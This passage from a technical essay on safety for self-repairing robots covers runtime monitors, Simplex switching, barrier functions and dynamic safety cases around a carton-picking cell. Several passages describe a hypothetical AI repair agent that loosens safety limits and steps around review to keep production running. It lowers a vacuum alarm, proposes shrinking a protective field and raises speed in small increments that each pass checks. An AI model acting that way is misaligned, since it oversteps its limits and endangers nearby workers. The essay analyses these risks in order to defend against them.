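Supporters of self-repair can fairly answer that engineers calculate low failure rates rather than measure them by watching a whole machine. For a protective stop, they work out the rate for the whole function from manufacturers' estimates of how often each part fails and from the way the parts connect. Most fixes also leave most of the machine unchanged, so fitting a new suction cup of the same type shouldn't invalidate what engineers know about the brakes.

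*Compositional proof* applies this idea to behaviour. Engineers give each part of the system a contract stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about the other parts. The protective stop might guarantee that the arm has stopped before anyone walking in from the aisle reaches it, assuming that the arm moves at no more than 1.5 m/s and stops within 0.30 seconds. The new pick program keeps the same speed, gripper and cartons, so the proof for the protective stop still holds. Only the drop rate needs a new check, and the model for that check has only a handful of states.

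The rules in Arya and colleagues' method may allow several moves in the same situation, and PRISM can check the worst choice among them. If that choice meets the requirements, so does any controller that keeps to the allowed moves, including one not yet written. An integrator could likewise verify the carton cell once with a limit of two attempts and a fixed top speed, and then accept any pick program that stays within those limits.

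Much of this has yet to be done for robots that adapt. The mathematical language behind Baxter and colleagues' models supports compositional proof, but they describe applying it to adaptive systems as a major line of future work.

Factories can reuse test evidence, but mainly for fixes chosen from a predefined list. If a thousand cells use the same retry program, factories can combine their test hours, but a program that a language model writes for one cell starts with none. This is a good reason not to use generated fixes where safety depends on test hours.

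Contracts protect people only if they list every assumption that matters. Software components interact through messages, which engineers can write down completely. The parts of a robot cell also affect each other through weight, air pressure, heat and floor space. The heavier gripper breaks the contract for the protective stop, but a check will catch this only if the contract gives the stopping time and somebody has measured it with that gripper.

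The contract for the two-attempt pick program would need to state that no more than 35% of attempts miss. A proof can show that the program is acceptable if the miss rate stays within that limit, but someone still has to count the misses as the cell runs.

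## Limiting the robot while a change runs

A *runtime monitor* is a component that watches the running robot and intervenes when the robot is about to break a stated limit. For the two-attempt pick program, the monitor could count the misses in the last 100 attempts and withdraw the program when the count passes 40. If the true miss rate is 30%, the count passes 40 by chance about 1% of the time. If a worn cup has raised the rate to 50%, the count passes 40 about 97% of the time. The monitor would usually fail to detect a rate of 38%, which is also over the limit of 35%.

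If each attempt takes ten seconds, 100 attempts take about 17 minutes, and the cell drops too many cartons during that time. That may be acceptable if fallen cartons stay behind a guard. But an arm moving towards a person needs a limit that takes effect within a fraction of a second, whatever the new program does.

### Trusting only the simple part

Engineers can set such a limit without verifying the new program. They leave the adaptive part untrusted and make a smaller part, which they can verify, responsible for safety. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls this "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it with sorting. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one is simple enough. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not alter them, and a short check tests whether its output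 is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting, so the result is correct no matter who wrote the fast program.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and was new on that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

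A movement is harder to check than a sorted list because nobody can undo it. Sha proposes testing what state a command would leave the machine in, and rejecting the command if the simple controller might be unable to control the machine from that state. The simple controller must also run on time, and faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt it.

### When the switch comes in time

The *Simplex architecture* applies this idea to machines. It has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a baseline controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. In the carton cell, the advanced controller would be the rewritten pick program. (The language model that wrote it is far too slow to steer the arm.) Each control cycle runs like this:

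1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts every state that the machine could reach before the next check.
3. If all of these states are safe, and the baseline controller could still take over at the next check, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over now.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the switching rule exactly. Let x be the machine's state, u the proposed command and η the time until the next check. U is the set of unsafe states. R is the *recoverable region*, the states from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The decision module must switch if

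Reach≤η(x, u) ∩ U ≠ ∅ or Reach=η(x, u) ⊄ R

The left-hand condition is true if the machine could enter an unsafe state before the next check. The right-hand condition is true if, at that check, the machine could be in a state from which the baseline controller can't recover it. A machine that starts in the recoverable region and follows this rule stays safe.

Suppose the carton arm is moving towards the edge of its permitted space at 1.5 m/s, and the baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s², so the arm needs 0.225 m to stop. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the arm can travel another 0.15 m before the next check, so the module must switch to the baseline controller whenever less than 0.375 m remains. With a check every 0.01 seconds, it could wait until 0.24 m remains.

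The heavier gripper invalidates this calculation, as it did the size of the protective field. The arm now brakes at 3.3 m/s² and needs about 0.34 m to stop. If the module still switches at 0.375 m, the arm can cross the edge at almost 0.9 m/s. The baseline controller is the same verified program, but the recoverable region has shrunk and the decision module has not been updated. Simplex is therefore better suited to software fixes than to fixes that change the machine. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, and only if the decision module and the baseline controller run correctly in every cycle.

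Running safety functions correctly takes some care when they share a computer with a neural network. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put the network and the safety functions in two isolated domains on one chip. If the network's output is unsafe or late, the safe domain takes over. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

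The system also needs a rule for when the baseline controller should hand back control. Damare and colleagues return control when another switch seems unlikely for several cycles. They can rely on this rule of thumb because the rule for switching to the baseline controller already keeps the machine safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires a minimum time under the baseline controller, since rapid alternation can make a machine unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. Neither rule covers which pick program a self-repairing robot should run after switching back. If a new pick program triggers the baseline controller, the cell should probably return to the old program, because the new one will tend to cause the same trouble again.

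### Control barrier functions

Simplex lets the advanced controller run until the last safe moment, then replaces it. A *safety filter* adjusts each command as little as possible. Neither is better in general. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that filters introduce chattering, a rapid switching of corrections. Simplex limits the machine to states from which engineers can prove it can recover, which may be far fewer than the states from which it really can.

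Most recent filters for robot arms use a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive or zero when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive number called the gain. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition can't leave the safe set. When the planned command breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it.

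For a robot near a person, h can be the distance d between them minus a safe distance, here 0.5 m. If the robot approaches at speed v_r and the person at v_h, the distance shrinks at v_r + v_h, and the condition becomes

v_r ≤ α (d − 0.5) − v_h

With a gain of 1 per second, a robot may approach a standing person at up to 1.5 m/s when they are 2.0 m apart, but at only 0.3 m/s when they are 0.8 m apart. If the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the robot would have to back away at 0.1 m/s or more at 2.0 m, and at 1.3 m/s or more at 0.8 m.

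A higher gain lets the robot work faster near people but makes it brake harder. A robot that follows the limit towards a standing person decelerates at α times its speed, where α is the gain. At 1.5 m/s, a gain of 1 requires braking at 1.5 m/s², and a gain of 3 requires 4.5 m/s². The carton arm can brake at 4.5 m/s² with its original gripper but not with the heavier one, so the safe range for the gain depends on what is attached to the arm.

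### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that the robot stays safe is correct, but it relies on assumptions about the robot, the sensors and the people nearby. Either a fix or normal daily operation can make any of these assumptions false.

| Assumption | How it can fail in the carton cell |
|---|---|
| The distance is right for the whole arm, including tool and carton | A new gripper is longer than the one in the model |
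| Sensors detect everyone | Someone stands behind a pallet |
| Nobody approaches faster than the filter expects | Someone runs |
| The arm can brake and reverse as commanded | A heavier tool slows it |
| A permitted movement always exists | The arm has to retreat but the conveyor is behind it |
| The filter runs continuously | Someone steps forward between two updates |
| The robot starts in a safe state | A person is already 0.4 m away when the cell restarts |

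Real filters update at intervals, so they meet the second-to-last assumption only approximately. For this reason, *Can I join you?* (2026), on groups of humanoid robots, describes its own filter as "a safety intervention rather than a guarantee of collision-free behavior". *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference, warns that noise and modelling errors can push a system out of the safe set. The same mathematics then brings the system back in, which helps when a robot has drifted a little too close to a wall but does not undo a collision with a person.

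### Tests on robot arms

The test closest to the carton cell's standards used a Universal Robots UR10e, an ordinary industrial arm. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) builds a barrier function from the standard's separation rules. The function uses a person's measured speed and acceleration to predict how close the arm would come to them if it began an emergency stop now. The paper compares two controllers based on this function with a standard module that slows the arm along a fixed path. All three ran the same pick-and-place task for 15,000 simulated seconds beside a recording of a real person's movements.

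| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard module | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier function, free to leave its path | 994 | 63% | not applicable |
| Barrier function, slows down and stays near its path | 789 | 93% | 81% |

The arm that completed 994 laps missed more than a third of its waypoints and swerved into the operator's workspace, so its lap count overstates how well it worked. The third controller is the stronger candidate, with 19 times as many laps as the standard module. Much of that gain comes from replacing a pessimistic assumption about the person with a measurement, so it depends on the camera and radar that take the measurement.

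The physical arm was sometimes closer to the person than the minimum distance and still moving towards them. Parma and colleagues explain that the arm couldn't reverse quickly enough when the person moved fast. They suggest a larger safety margin, which would lose some of those laps. When the third controller can find no permitted command, it brakes as hard as it can. This is a sensible fallback, but the guarantee no longer holds by then.

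Other filters protect arms that neural networks control. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) build a barrier function from depth-camera data several times as the arm works, and apply it to the whole arm and anything the arm is holding. In simulation, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%. They also ran the filter on a physical Franka arm with moving obstacles and people interfering. Their guarantee holds only if obstacles never appear smaller in the camera data than they are.

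In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), a small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with a filter and 11 of 16 without. With so few runs, the true rate with the filter could be anywhere from 4% to 46%. In simulation, the rate with the filter was 27%. The timing is more encouraging, because the filter can react to a moving obstacle long before the neural network produces a new plan. The filter needed about 2.2 milliseconds per update even in slow cases, while one call to the network took 177 milliseconds. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), filters that ask a vision-language model to identify the obstacles can't follow anything that moves, because the query is too slow to repeat during a task.

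Collision rates of 9% or 27% would be far too high for a protective stop, which at PL d may fail dangerously at most once in a million hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because these are research filters tested in deliberately cluttered scenes, and most of the obstacles were objects rather than people. Still, a factory should use such a filter only to make protective stops rarer, and rely on a conventional scanner and safety controller to stop the robot when the filter fails.

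In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at the robot maker Neuromeka ran a two-armed soldering robot without a fence on a live motor production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes. A safety monitor used a neural network to turn laser-scanner data into a three-dimensional map of what was near the robot. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed when something entered an outer zone and stopped when something entered an inner one. It made 108 motors while workers came and went. Five hours without an injury is almost no evidence about rare failures, and Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype that would need much more validation before certification.

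### Speed limits for hands and heads

In Fraunhofer IFF's test cell, part of the RoboSAPIENS project, the robot's limit depends on what it might hit. The cell combines speed and separation monitoring with *power and force limiting*, which permits contact but keeps it too gentle to injure (Fraunhofer IFF, 2026). A camera system tracks the person as a three-dimensional skeleton, according to All About Industries. The robot slows near a hand until a collision wouldn't be painful, and it slows much more near a head. The system also accounts for whether the arm could clamp a body part against a fixed structure, because a pinned person can't recoil.

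Most industrial cells can't detect which part of a person's body the robot might hit. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety limits, explains that a cell without body tracking must use the limit for the most delicate part, typically the face. Kim and colleagues limited their robot's energy to 0.11 joules for the face and 0.49 joules for the hand. Because energy grows with the square of speed, a robot that could hit only a hand may move about twice as fast as one that could hit a face. If the camera mistakes a face for a hand, the robot may hit it with more than four times the permitted energy.

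Kim and colleagues' robot exceeded the energy limit for contact with the face, reaching up to 0.295 joules in its slow mode. They considered contact with the head unlikely because the arm works between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor. The robot would have met the limit if its slow mode had run at 43% of normal speed instead of 70%, which would only require changing a setting.

Contact limits are of little use for the carton cell because a 12 kg carton alone has 0.49 joules of kinetic energy at 0.29 m/s, a fifth of the arm's normal speed. Risk-dependent speed suits light arms that share a table with someone. But Fraunhofer IFF has not published how much speed the method gains or how many people the system fails to detect, so for now the case shows a plausible design more than a tested one.

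### A carton falls at a safe distance

All these limits concern the robot's position and speed, and the fix that lowers the carton cell's vacuum alarm from 50 to 25 kPa changes neither. If someone steps into the protective field when the leaking gripper is down to 25 kPa, the arm stops without reaching them, and a barrier function on the distance stays positive. But the arm's deceleration peaks at 10 m/s², and the carton starts to slide at 3.4 m/s².

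If the carton leaves the gripper at 1.5 m/s from a height of 1.5 m, it lands up to 0.8 m further on. The protective field is only large enough to stop the arm before it reaches an outstretched hand, so the carton can hit the person's legs.

Wilkinson and colleagues' filter does include held objects, and they prove that a held object stays clear of obstacles along with the arm. The proof assumes that the object remains rigidly fixed to the gripper. That is reasonable for a two-fingered gripper holding a block, but the lowered alarm puts it in doubt.

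This suggests dividing hazards into two kinds. A *motion hazard* comes from where the robot is or how it moves, and a geometric limit can guard against it. A *process hazard* comes from what the robot is doing to the material or equipment, and requires a monitor for the physical quantity that must stay within safe limits.

| Hazard | Kind | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The arm strikes a person | Motion | Distance and speed |
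| The arm leaves its permitted space | Motion | Joint positions |
| A carton slides off during a stop | Process | Vacuum, carton weight and braking rate |
| A sealing bar sets cardboard alight | Process | Temperature and contact time |
| A retry program drops too many cartons | Process | Misses and drops |

The friction model used for the vacuum threshold earlier gives the monitor its limit. To hold a carton of mass m during braking at rate a, cups with a sealed area A and a friction coefficient μ need a pressure difference of at least

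p = m (g + a/μ) / A

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With 12 kg, 10 m/s², a coefficient of 0.5 and 80 cm², this is about 45 kPa. The original alarm at 50 kPa therefore has a margin of about 5 kPa. If a leak costs 2 kPa per second, the cell has roughly 2.5 seconds after the alarm to put the carton down before a protective stop could throw it. With the alarm at 25 kPa, the warning comes about ten seconds after that point.

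The vacuum monitor has its own recoverable region and needs a different baseline action. A hard stop would be the worst response to a weak grip, so the arm should slow gently and lower the carton. The protective stop can't be that gentle, though. Stopping from full speed with a peak deceleration below 3.4 m/s² would take about 0.9 seconds, and the separation formula would then require a field of 3.3 m instead of 2.0 m.

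The monitor must also be separate from the alarm that the repair agent may adjust. If the cell has only one vacuum threshold and the agent can change it, lowering it removes both the fault message and the protection. The monitor's limit should come from the integrator's risk assessment, because a limit taken from the agent's document store could also come from the wrong gripper's manual.

Process monitors vary in how reliably they detect faults. After their factory run, Kim and colleagues added detectors for eight production problems, including two cases of badly seated cables that workers had found during inspection. In later stress tests, an electrical signal from the solder feeder revealed every feeder fault, image matching caught 96.7% of missing or wrong cables, and a classifier caught 78% of soldering failures. These detectors protect product quality, and a 78% detection rate may be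 good enough for that. Where a fault can hurt someone, a direct physical signal such as vacuum is a much better way to detect it than a neural network's classification of an image.

### Conditions that nobody listed

An integrator can only write monitors for hazards it has thought of. An anomaly detector is meant to help with the rest by learning how the robot normally behaves and raising an alarm when it behaves differently, whatever the cause.

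ODiSAR, another product of the RoboSAPIENS project, is a detector of this kind. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*. A neural network is trained to predict a robot's next movements and then reconstruct its own prediction. A poor reconstruction suggests that the situation is unlike the training data. The network also makes each prediction several times with random parts switched off, and a wide spread among the results indicates that the prediction is uncertain. The alarm threshold is normally a set number of standard deviations above the average error on familiar data. The detector then lists the most abnormal-looking measurements, which could help a repair system find the cause.

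The researchers tested the detector in simulation on a ferry and on a wheeled robot in an office, but not on a robot arm. For the wheeled robot, they added noise to its position and speed readings for 80 seconds and checked whether the detector flagged the problem. At a setting that caught 95% of the abnormal periods, the detector correctly classified 94.4% of the normal ones as normal. A simpler detector that used only the prediction error did so for 88%.

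That leaves a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. If the carton cell checked one period every minute, it would have about 80 false alarms a day. The detector also labelled every prediction for the wheeled robot "confident", including the wrong ones, which Isaku and colleagues read as a sign of overconfidence. For the ferry, it reported uncertainty more often when conditions were abnormal, as it should. The researchers found it hard to collect abnormal data from a physical robot, since giving it faulty sensors may be dangerous.

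Even a successful fix changes the robot's behaviour, so the anomaly detector may flag it. If someone then retrains the detector on the new behaviour, a bad fix becomes part of what it treats as normal. For example, a detector retrained on a month of data from a gripper running at 30 kPa will treat that pressure as normal. An alarm is a good reason to slow down and have someone look, but the absence of one is poor evidence that a fix is safe.

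### Language models that write or assist monitors

Writing a monitor for each process hazard takes skilled work, because an engineer has to turn a requirement in ordinary language into an exact rule about sequences of events. Language models are good at this sort of translation. In *runtime verification*, software checks a running system against such rules. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes three ways to combine runtime verification with language models, but reports no experiments. The model can draft the rules from written requirements, it can predict what is likely to happen next so that the monitor intervenes earlier, or the monitor can supervise the model.

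Supervision is the simplest of these for a repair agent. The monitor checks each output against fixed limits and doesn't need to follow the model's reasoning. It can reject a forbidden command, check that "air supply isolated" comes before "remove cup", or estimate whether the agent's next steps are likely to cause a problem.

Using a model to draft rules is risky because it can make up missing numbers. Given the requirement "stop lifting if the vacuum is too weak", it might produce a well-formed rule with an invented threshold of 25 kPa. Ferrando insists that nobody should accept a generated rule without formal validation, but validation against the written requirement would pass this rule because the requirement gives no number. Someone who knows the cell has to supply the threshold.

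The main difficulty with prediction is that querying a language model may take longer than the time available. Ferrando suggests using smaller models or making predictions in advance, and having the monitor ignore unreliable predictions and fall back on ordinary checking. A factory could make this safer by allowing the model's predictions to slow the robot or stop it early, but never to cancel a stop or relax a limit. A wrong prediction would then reduce production time without weakening protection.

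Certification is harder because the safety standards for cars and aircraft software that Ferrando discusses require structured evidence connecting each requirement to the software and its tests, and a language model changes with every update. Ferrando argues that certifiers should also come to accept evidence gathered while the system runs. For machinery, if the model only drafts a rule, engineers can review and test the finished monitor like any other code, although under ISO/IEC TR 5469 the model would still count as a tool for developing a safety function. If the monitor consults the model while the robot runs, the model is part of the safety function, and TR 5469 lists no suitable requirements for AI that existing methods can't make safe enough.

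Most published designs avoid this by keeping the language model above a conventional safety layer. In a design that Burn, Short and colleagues describe in *Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative and Industrial Robotics*, a language model plans a task from retrieved documents, a digital twin tests the plan, an ordinary industrial controller carries it out, and a separate layer monitors force and collision risk. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex switching in the safety layer. Burn and colleagues call their design a conceptual framework that still needs testing in simulation and on physical robots, so nobody has yet made the certification argument for it.

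### False stops and the pressure to loosen limits

Every monitor will sometimes stop a robot that is working correctly. Ten monitors that each raise one false alarm a week stop the cell more than once a day, and staff soon learn which monitor to blame. A repair agent whose goal is to keep the line running would also identify that monitor as the problem, as in the proposal to shrink the protective field.

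The complaint behind this pressure is often justified. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German system integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can do. Parma and colleagues' standard module kept people safe by running the arm at 15% of its planned speed, and few factories would buy a robot to run it that slowly. Stopping a cell whenever someone walks past also means restarting it each time, which brings risks.

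A robot's limits can loosen even when no one changes a safety setting. A limit may depend on one assumption, such as how fast people walk, which *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* set at 0.8 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s. In the barrier-function example, a robot 2.0 m from someone walking at 0.8 m/s may approach at 0.7 m/s, but if the person is walking at 1.6 m/s, the robot should back away. The same paper shows that ordinary control settings change how long a robot spends inside its separation distance, so an agent that adjusts them to make motion smoother could also make the robot more or less safe.

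Limits can reasonably vary within a range that engineers have validated. By the vacuum formula, 25 kPa can hold cartons of up to about 6.7 kg, even in a full protective stop. The agent's proposed threshold would be fine on a line that packs light cartons, if the safety controller receives a reliable weight and sets the limit itself. Fraunhofer IFF's *Technologies for Safe Robot Applications* describes the equivalent for distances, which change with the arm's position and speed.

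Recorded data can help engineers choose the range. Bajrami and colleagues replayed their recordings of people near a cell against several possible fields, each with the highest speed it allows. A large field permits a fast arm but stops it often, and a small field does the reverse, so a field between the extremes may be the most productive. They conclude that the best time to do this is before the cell goes into service, when there is no accepted safety concept to reopen. Only 32% of the integrators in the survey thought a running cell was worth reassessing this way.

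The other reply is better sensing. Kim and colleagues replayed data from the production of ten motors and estimated that their three-dimensional monitor added 9% to production time, compared with 23% for stopping whenever anything came within a fixed 0.2 m of the table. Certified camera systems for tracking people have also begun to reach the market, according to Parma and colleagues, so this kind of improvement could become part of the safety controller.

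Better sensing can remove unnecessary stops, but it can't shorten a loaded arm's braking distance or make a weak vacuum hold a carton. If stops are frequent and necessary, the factory has to move the aisle, slow the arm or repair the gripper. A repair agent can safely be allowed to tighten a limit at any time, but loosening one should wait for an engineer, even if the line is stopped.

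## Keeping the safety argument valid after many changes

An engineer deciding whether to loosen a limit needs to know what the limit protects and how anyone established that it was enough. A *safety case* should answer both questions. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety cases are common in aviation, rail and nuclear power. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Keeping a document like that accurate is hard even when engineers change the system only a few times a year, and the carton robot makes 18 fixes a month.

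### A safety case for the carton cell

A *claim* is a statement that is true or false, such as "the arm stops before anyone can reach it". *Evidence* is an established fact, such as a measured stopping time. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. An *assumption* is something the argument needs but nobody has shown, such as how fast people walk.

The top claim for the carton cell might be that it is acceptably safe to run beside the aisle with cartons of up to 12 kg. Four smaller claims support it:

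| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopping:** the arm stops before anyone walking in can reach it | The required distance is 1.97 m and the field extends 2.0 m | Stopping time of 0.30 s, measured from 1.5 m/s with the original gripper | People walk at no more than 1.6 m/s |
| **Holding:** cartons stay on the gripper during a protective stop | A carton needs 45 kPa and the alarm is at 50 kPa | Hard-braking test with a 12 kg weight | Cartons are no heavier or more slippery than the test weight |
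| **Dropping:** the arm drops at most 1.35% of cartons | One attempt per carton drops 1.00% | Records of past picks | Future cartons resemble past ones |
| **Restarting:** the cell restarts only when nobody is inside | The safety controller blocks a restart while the scanner detects someone | Test of the scanner's coverage | Nobody is hidden behind a pallet |

A real safety case would have many more claims, and these four support the top claim only if they cover every hazard that matters. Yan and colleagues reproduce a textbook example that includes "All hazards have been identified" as an assumption.

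### What a fix invalidates

Engineers write a *static* safety case before a system enters service, and it stays valid as long as the system matches its description. A *dynamic* safety case changes with the system. New measurements raise or lower confidence in a claim, and when the machine changes, engineers must reassess the claims affected. They find those claims through *change-impact analysis*, which starts with whatever the fix alters. They identify every assumption and piece of evidence that depends on it, then trace these to the claims they support.

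| Fix | Claims affected | Evidence that expires |
|---|---|---|
| Swap a suction cup | Holding | The braking test, until the robot repeats it |
| Fit the heavier gripper | Stopping, holding | The stopping time and the braking test |
| Shrink the protective field | Stopping, restarting | The test of the scanner's coverage |
| Rewrite the pick program with retries | Dropping | The drop rate for one attempt per carton |
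| Lower the vacuum alarm threshold | Holding | None |
| Raise speed by 3% | Stopping, holding | The stopping time and the braking test, both from 1.5 m/s |

Lowering the vacuum threshold is dangerous even though all the evidence remains valid. A carton still needs 45 kPa, and the new threshold is below that, so the safety claim is now false. An impact analysis that only looks for expired evidence would miss this fix, so it also has to recheck each argument with the new values.

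*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that should trigger an analysis, including new tools, payloads, software, sensor calibration and tasks. It recommends targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluating the robot after major ones, such as changes to its body. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that engineers tend to redo more work than necessary. The extra work wastes money, but missing a dependency can lead to injury.

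*Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing an updated robot policy together with its monitor, safety filter and fallback, rather than on its own. For a new pick program, that means also testing the vacuum monitor and the routine that puts a carton down, because engineers designed both around the old program's movements.

### What software can update by itself

Abeywickrama and colleagues designed a dynamic safety case for a wheeled robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order. A safety layer slows it when the radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one.

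The design has three phases. Before the robot enters service, model checkers check its software design, and the results become evidence in the safety case. In service, monitors track the assumptions and keep a confidence score for each claim. If the score falls below a set level, such as 0.95, the claim reopens. After a change, an impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers renew the evidence in an order based on its cost and importance to safety.

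The researchers have built the first phase. When an engineer saves a file of requirements, their software reruns the model checker PRISM and rewrites the matching part of the safety case. People still add the labels that connect a claim to a monitor, and they link the results of a second model checker by hand. The monitors, confidence scores and automatic impact analysis are future work.

Saving a file starts the update, so a robot that repairs itself could make a physical change, such as fitting a heavier gripper, without starting it. The cell would need a sensor or a strict procedure to record each physical change in the model.

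Yan and colleagues suggest putting this kind of update in the Legitimate step of the MAPLE-K loop, so that a fix goes ahead only once there is new evidence for it. Their tools make sure every linked requirement has a result, while people remain responsible for having the right requirements.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 112 earlier studies to propose reusable patterns for safety cases. The top claim in the pattern for AI systems that keep changing is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". This claim rests on a formal change procedure, a comparison with the previous version or another system, safety indicators that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the update.

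Their case study used a different pattern and did not involve robots. An AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. The average inconsistency was 3.0% between two people and 2.8% between a person and the model, against a limit of 5%. Software could calculate the difference, but people had to decide that consistency was worth measuring, that human pairs were a fair comparison and that 5% was acceptable.

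Confidence in a claim can also change from day to day. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a rule that raises confidence while no violations occur and cuts it promptly when one does. They demonstrated it in simulation on software that detects construction cones. The rule suits failures that happen often enough to be counted. In the carton cell, confidence in the stopping claim could rise for a year after the field became too small, because nobody had walked in at the wrong moment.

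### Ten small speed increases

A system can pass a comparison with its previous version every time and still get steadily worse. Suppose the carton cell's agent raises the arm's speed by 3% to recover lost time, and does so again after each of the next nine faults. The reviewer approves any change that lengthens the braking distance by less than 10% from its current value. At constant deceleration a, the braking distance from speed v is

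d = v² / 2a

so each increase multiplies it by 1.03² = 1.061. That is about 6%, or 1.4 cm the first time, and all ten changes pass. Together they multiply the speed by 1.03¹⁰ = 1.34 and the braking distance by 1.03²⁰ = 1.81.

| Increases | Speed | Braking distance | Required separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 m/s | 0.225 m | 1.965 m |
| 1 | 1.545 m/s | 0.239 m | 1.998 m |
| 2 | 1.591 m/s | 0.253 m | 2.032 m |
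| 5 | 1.739 m/s | 0.302 m | 2.143 m |
| 10 | 2.016 m/s | 0.406 m | 2.363 m |

The 2.0 m field is still long enough after the first speed increase, by 2 mm, but is too short after the second. After the tenth, the arm is 34% faster and its braking distance is 81% longer. In the worst case, it is still moving at about 0.89 m/s when it hits the outstretched hand of someone walking in, compared with 0.56 m/s for the heavier gripper.

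Braking harder would not make the cell safe, because the carton would slide. To stop from the new speed in the original 0.30 seconds, the arm would need 34% more deceleration, with a peak of 13.4 m/s², and a carton held at 50 kPa slides at 11.8 m/s².

The agent has a reason to keep raising the speed, even ten times in a row. Even if the whole work cycle runs 3% faster, the cell needs 45 hours to make up for an 81-minute stop. With 20 faults a month, the next fault will probably come sooner than that, and the agent will have as good a reason to add another 3% as it had before. It may also retrieve its own repair record, in which "raise speed by 3%" worked last time. Recording the absolute value, 1.545 m/s, would be safer, because applying it ten times has the same effect as applying it once.

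### Limits on accumulated change

The obvious remedy is to compare each proposal with the configuration that engineers originally assessed. With 1.5 m/s as the baseline, the 10% rule allows the first speed increase but not the second, which would make the braking distance 13% longer than the original.

A separate limit for each setting is still not enough, because different fixes can use up the same margin. The original cell has 3.5 cm of protective field to spare. A 3% speed increase uses 3.3 cm of it, and a slightly heavier gripper that adds 0.01 seconds to the stopping time uses 2.4 cm. Either fix is acceptable alone, but together they leave the field 2 cm too short. The cell therefore needs one running total of the required distance that includes the effect of every fix.

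Small risks also add up over many updates. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, apply the standard union bound to robots that update themselves. The chance of at least one harmful event over a series of updates is no greater than the sum of the chances for each update, even if the events are related. The carton robot makes 216 fixes a year. If each fix carries a risk of at most 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful event in a year is at most 21.6%. To keep that bound under 1%, the risk per fix would have to be below about 1 in 21,600. Zhou and colleagues point out that these estimates have to stay valid as the robot changes, and that failed trials of rejected updates add risk.

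Approvals should also expire. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends time-limited permissions for software that modifies itself. The speed increase is meant to make up lost time, so its approval could lapse after 45 hours. Approval for the retry program could lapse when the factory changes its carton supplier, because the new cartons could be dustier, which would raise the miss rate. Expiry dates are crude, but they force a review of conditions that change without a noticeable event, such as brake wear.

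When an approval lapses or a fix goes wrong, the cell has to return to an earlier state, a process called *rollback*. Rollback works only for effects that the system has a way to reverse.

Rolling back a single setting can create a hazard. Suppose the robot fits the heavier gripper and slows to 1.17 m/s so that the 2.0 m field is still sufficient. If someone later restores the old speed but leaves the gripper in place, the cell needs 2.32 m again. The old speed and the heavier gripper were each part of a safe configuration, but they are unsafe together with a 2.0 m field. The cell should therefore roll back only to complete configurations that engineers have assessed.

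### Copying a fix to other cells

A company with many cells will want to share fixes that work. Suppose another cell has the same gripper as the carton cell but packs 6 kg cartons. Its agent lowers the vacuum threshold to 25 kPa, which is enough to hold cartons of up to about 6.7 kg in a protective stop. The fix is safe there, and the cell soon runs for months without trouble. The 12 kg cell then reports low vacuum, and its agent finds the record of this fix and lowers the threshold there too. The record is accurate, but a 12 kg carton can now slide off during the protective stop when someone walks in.

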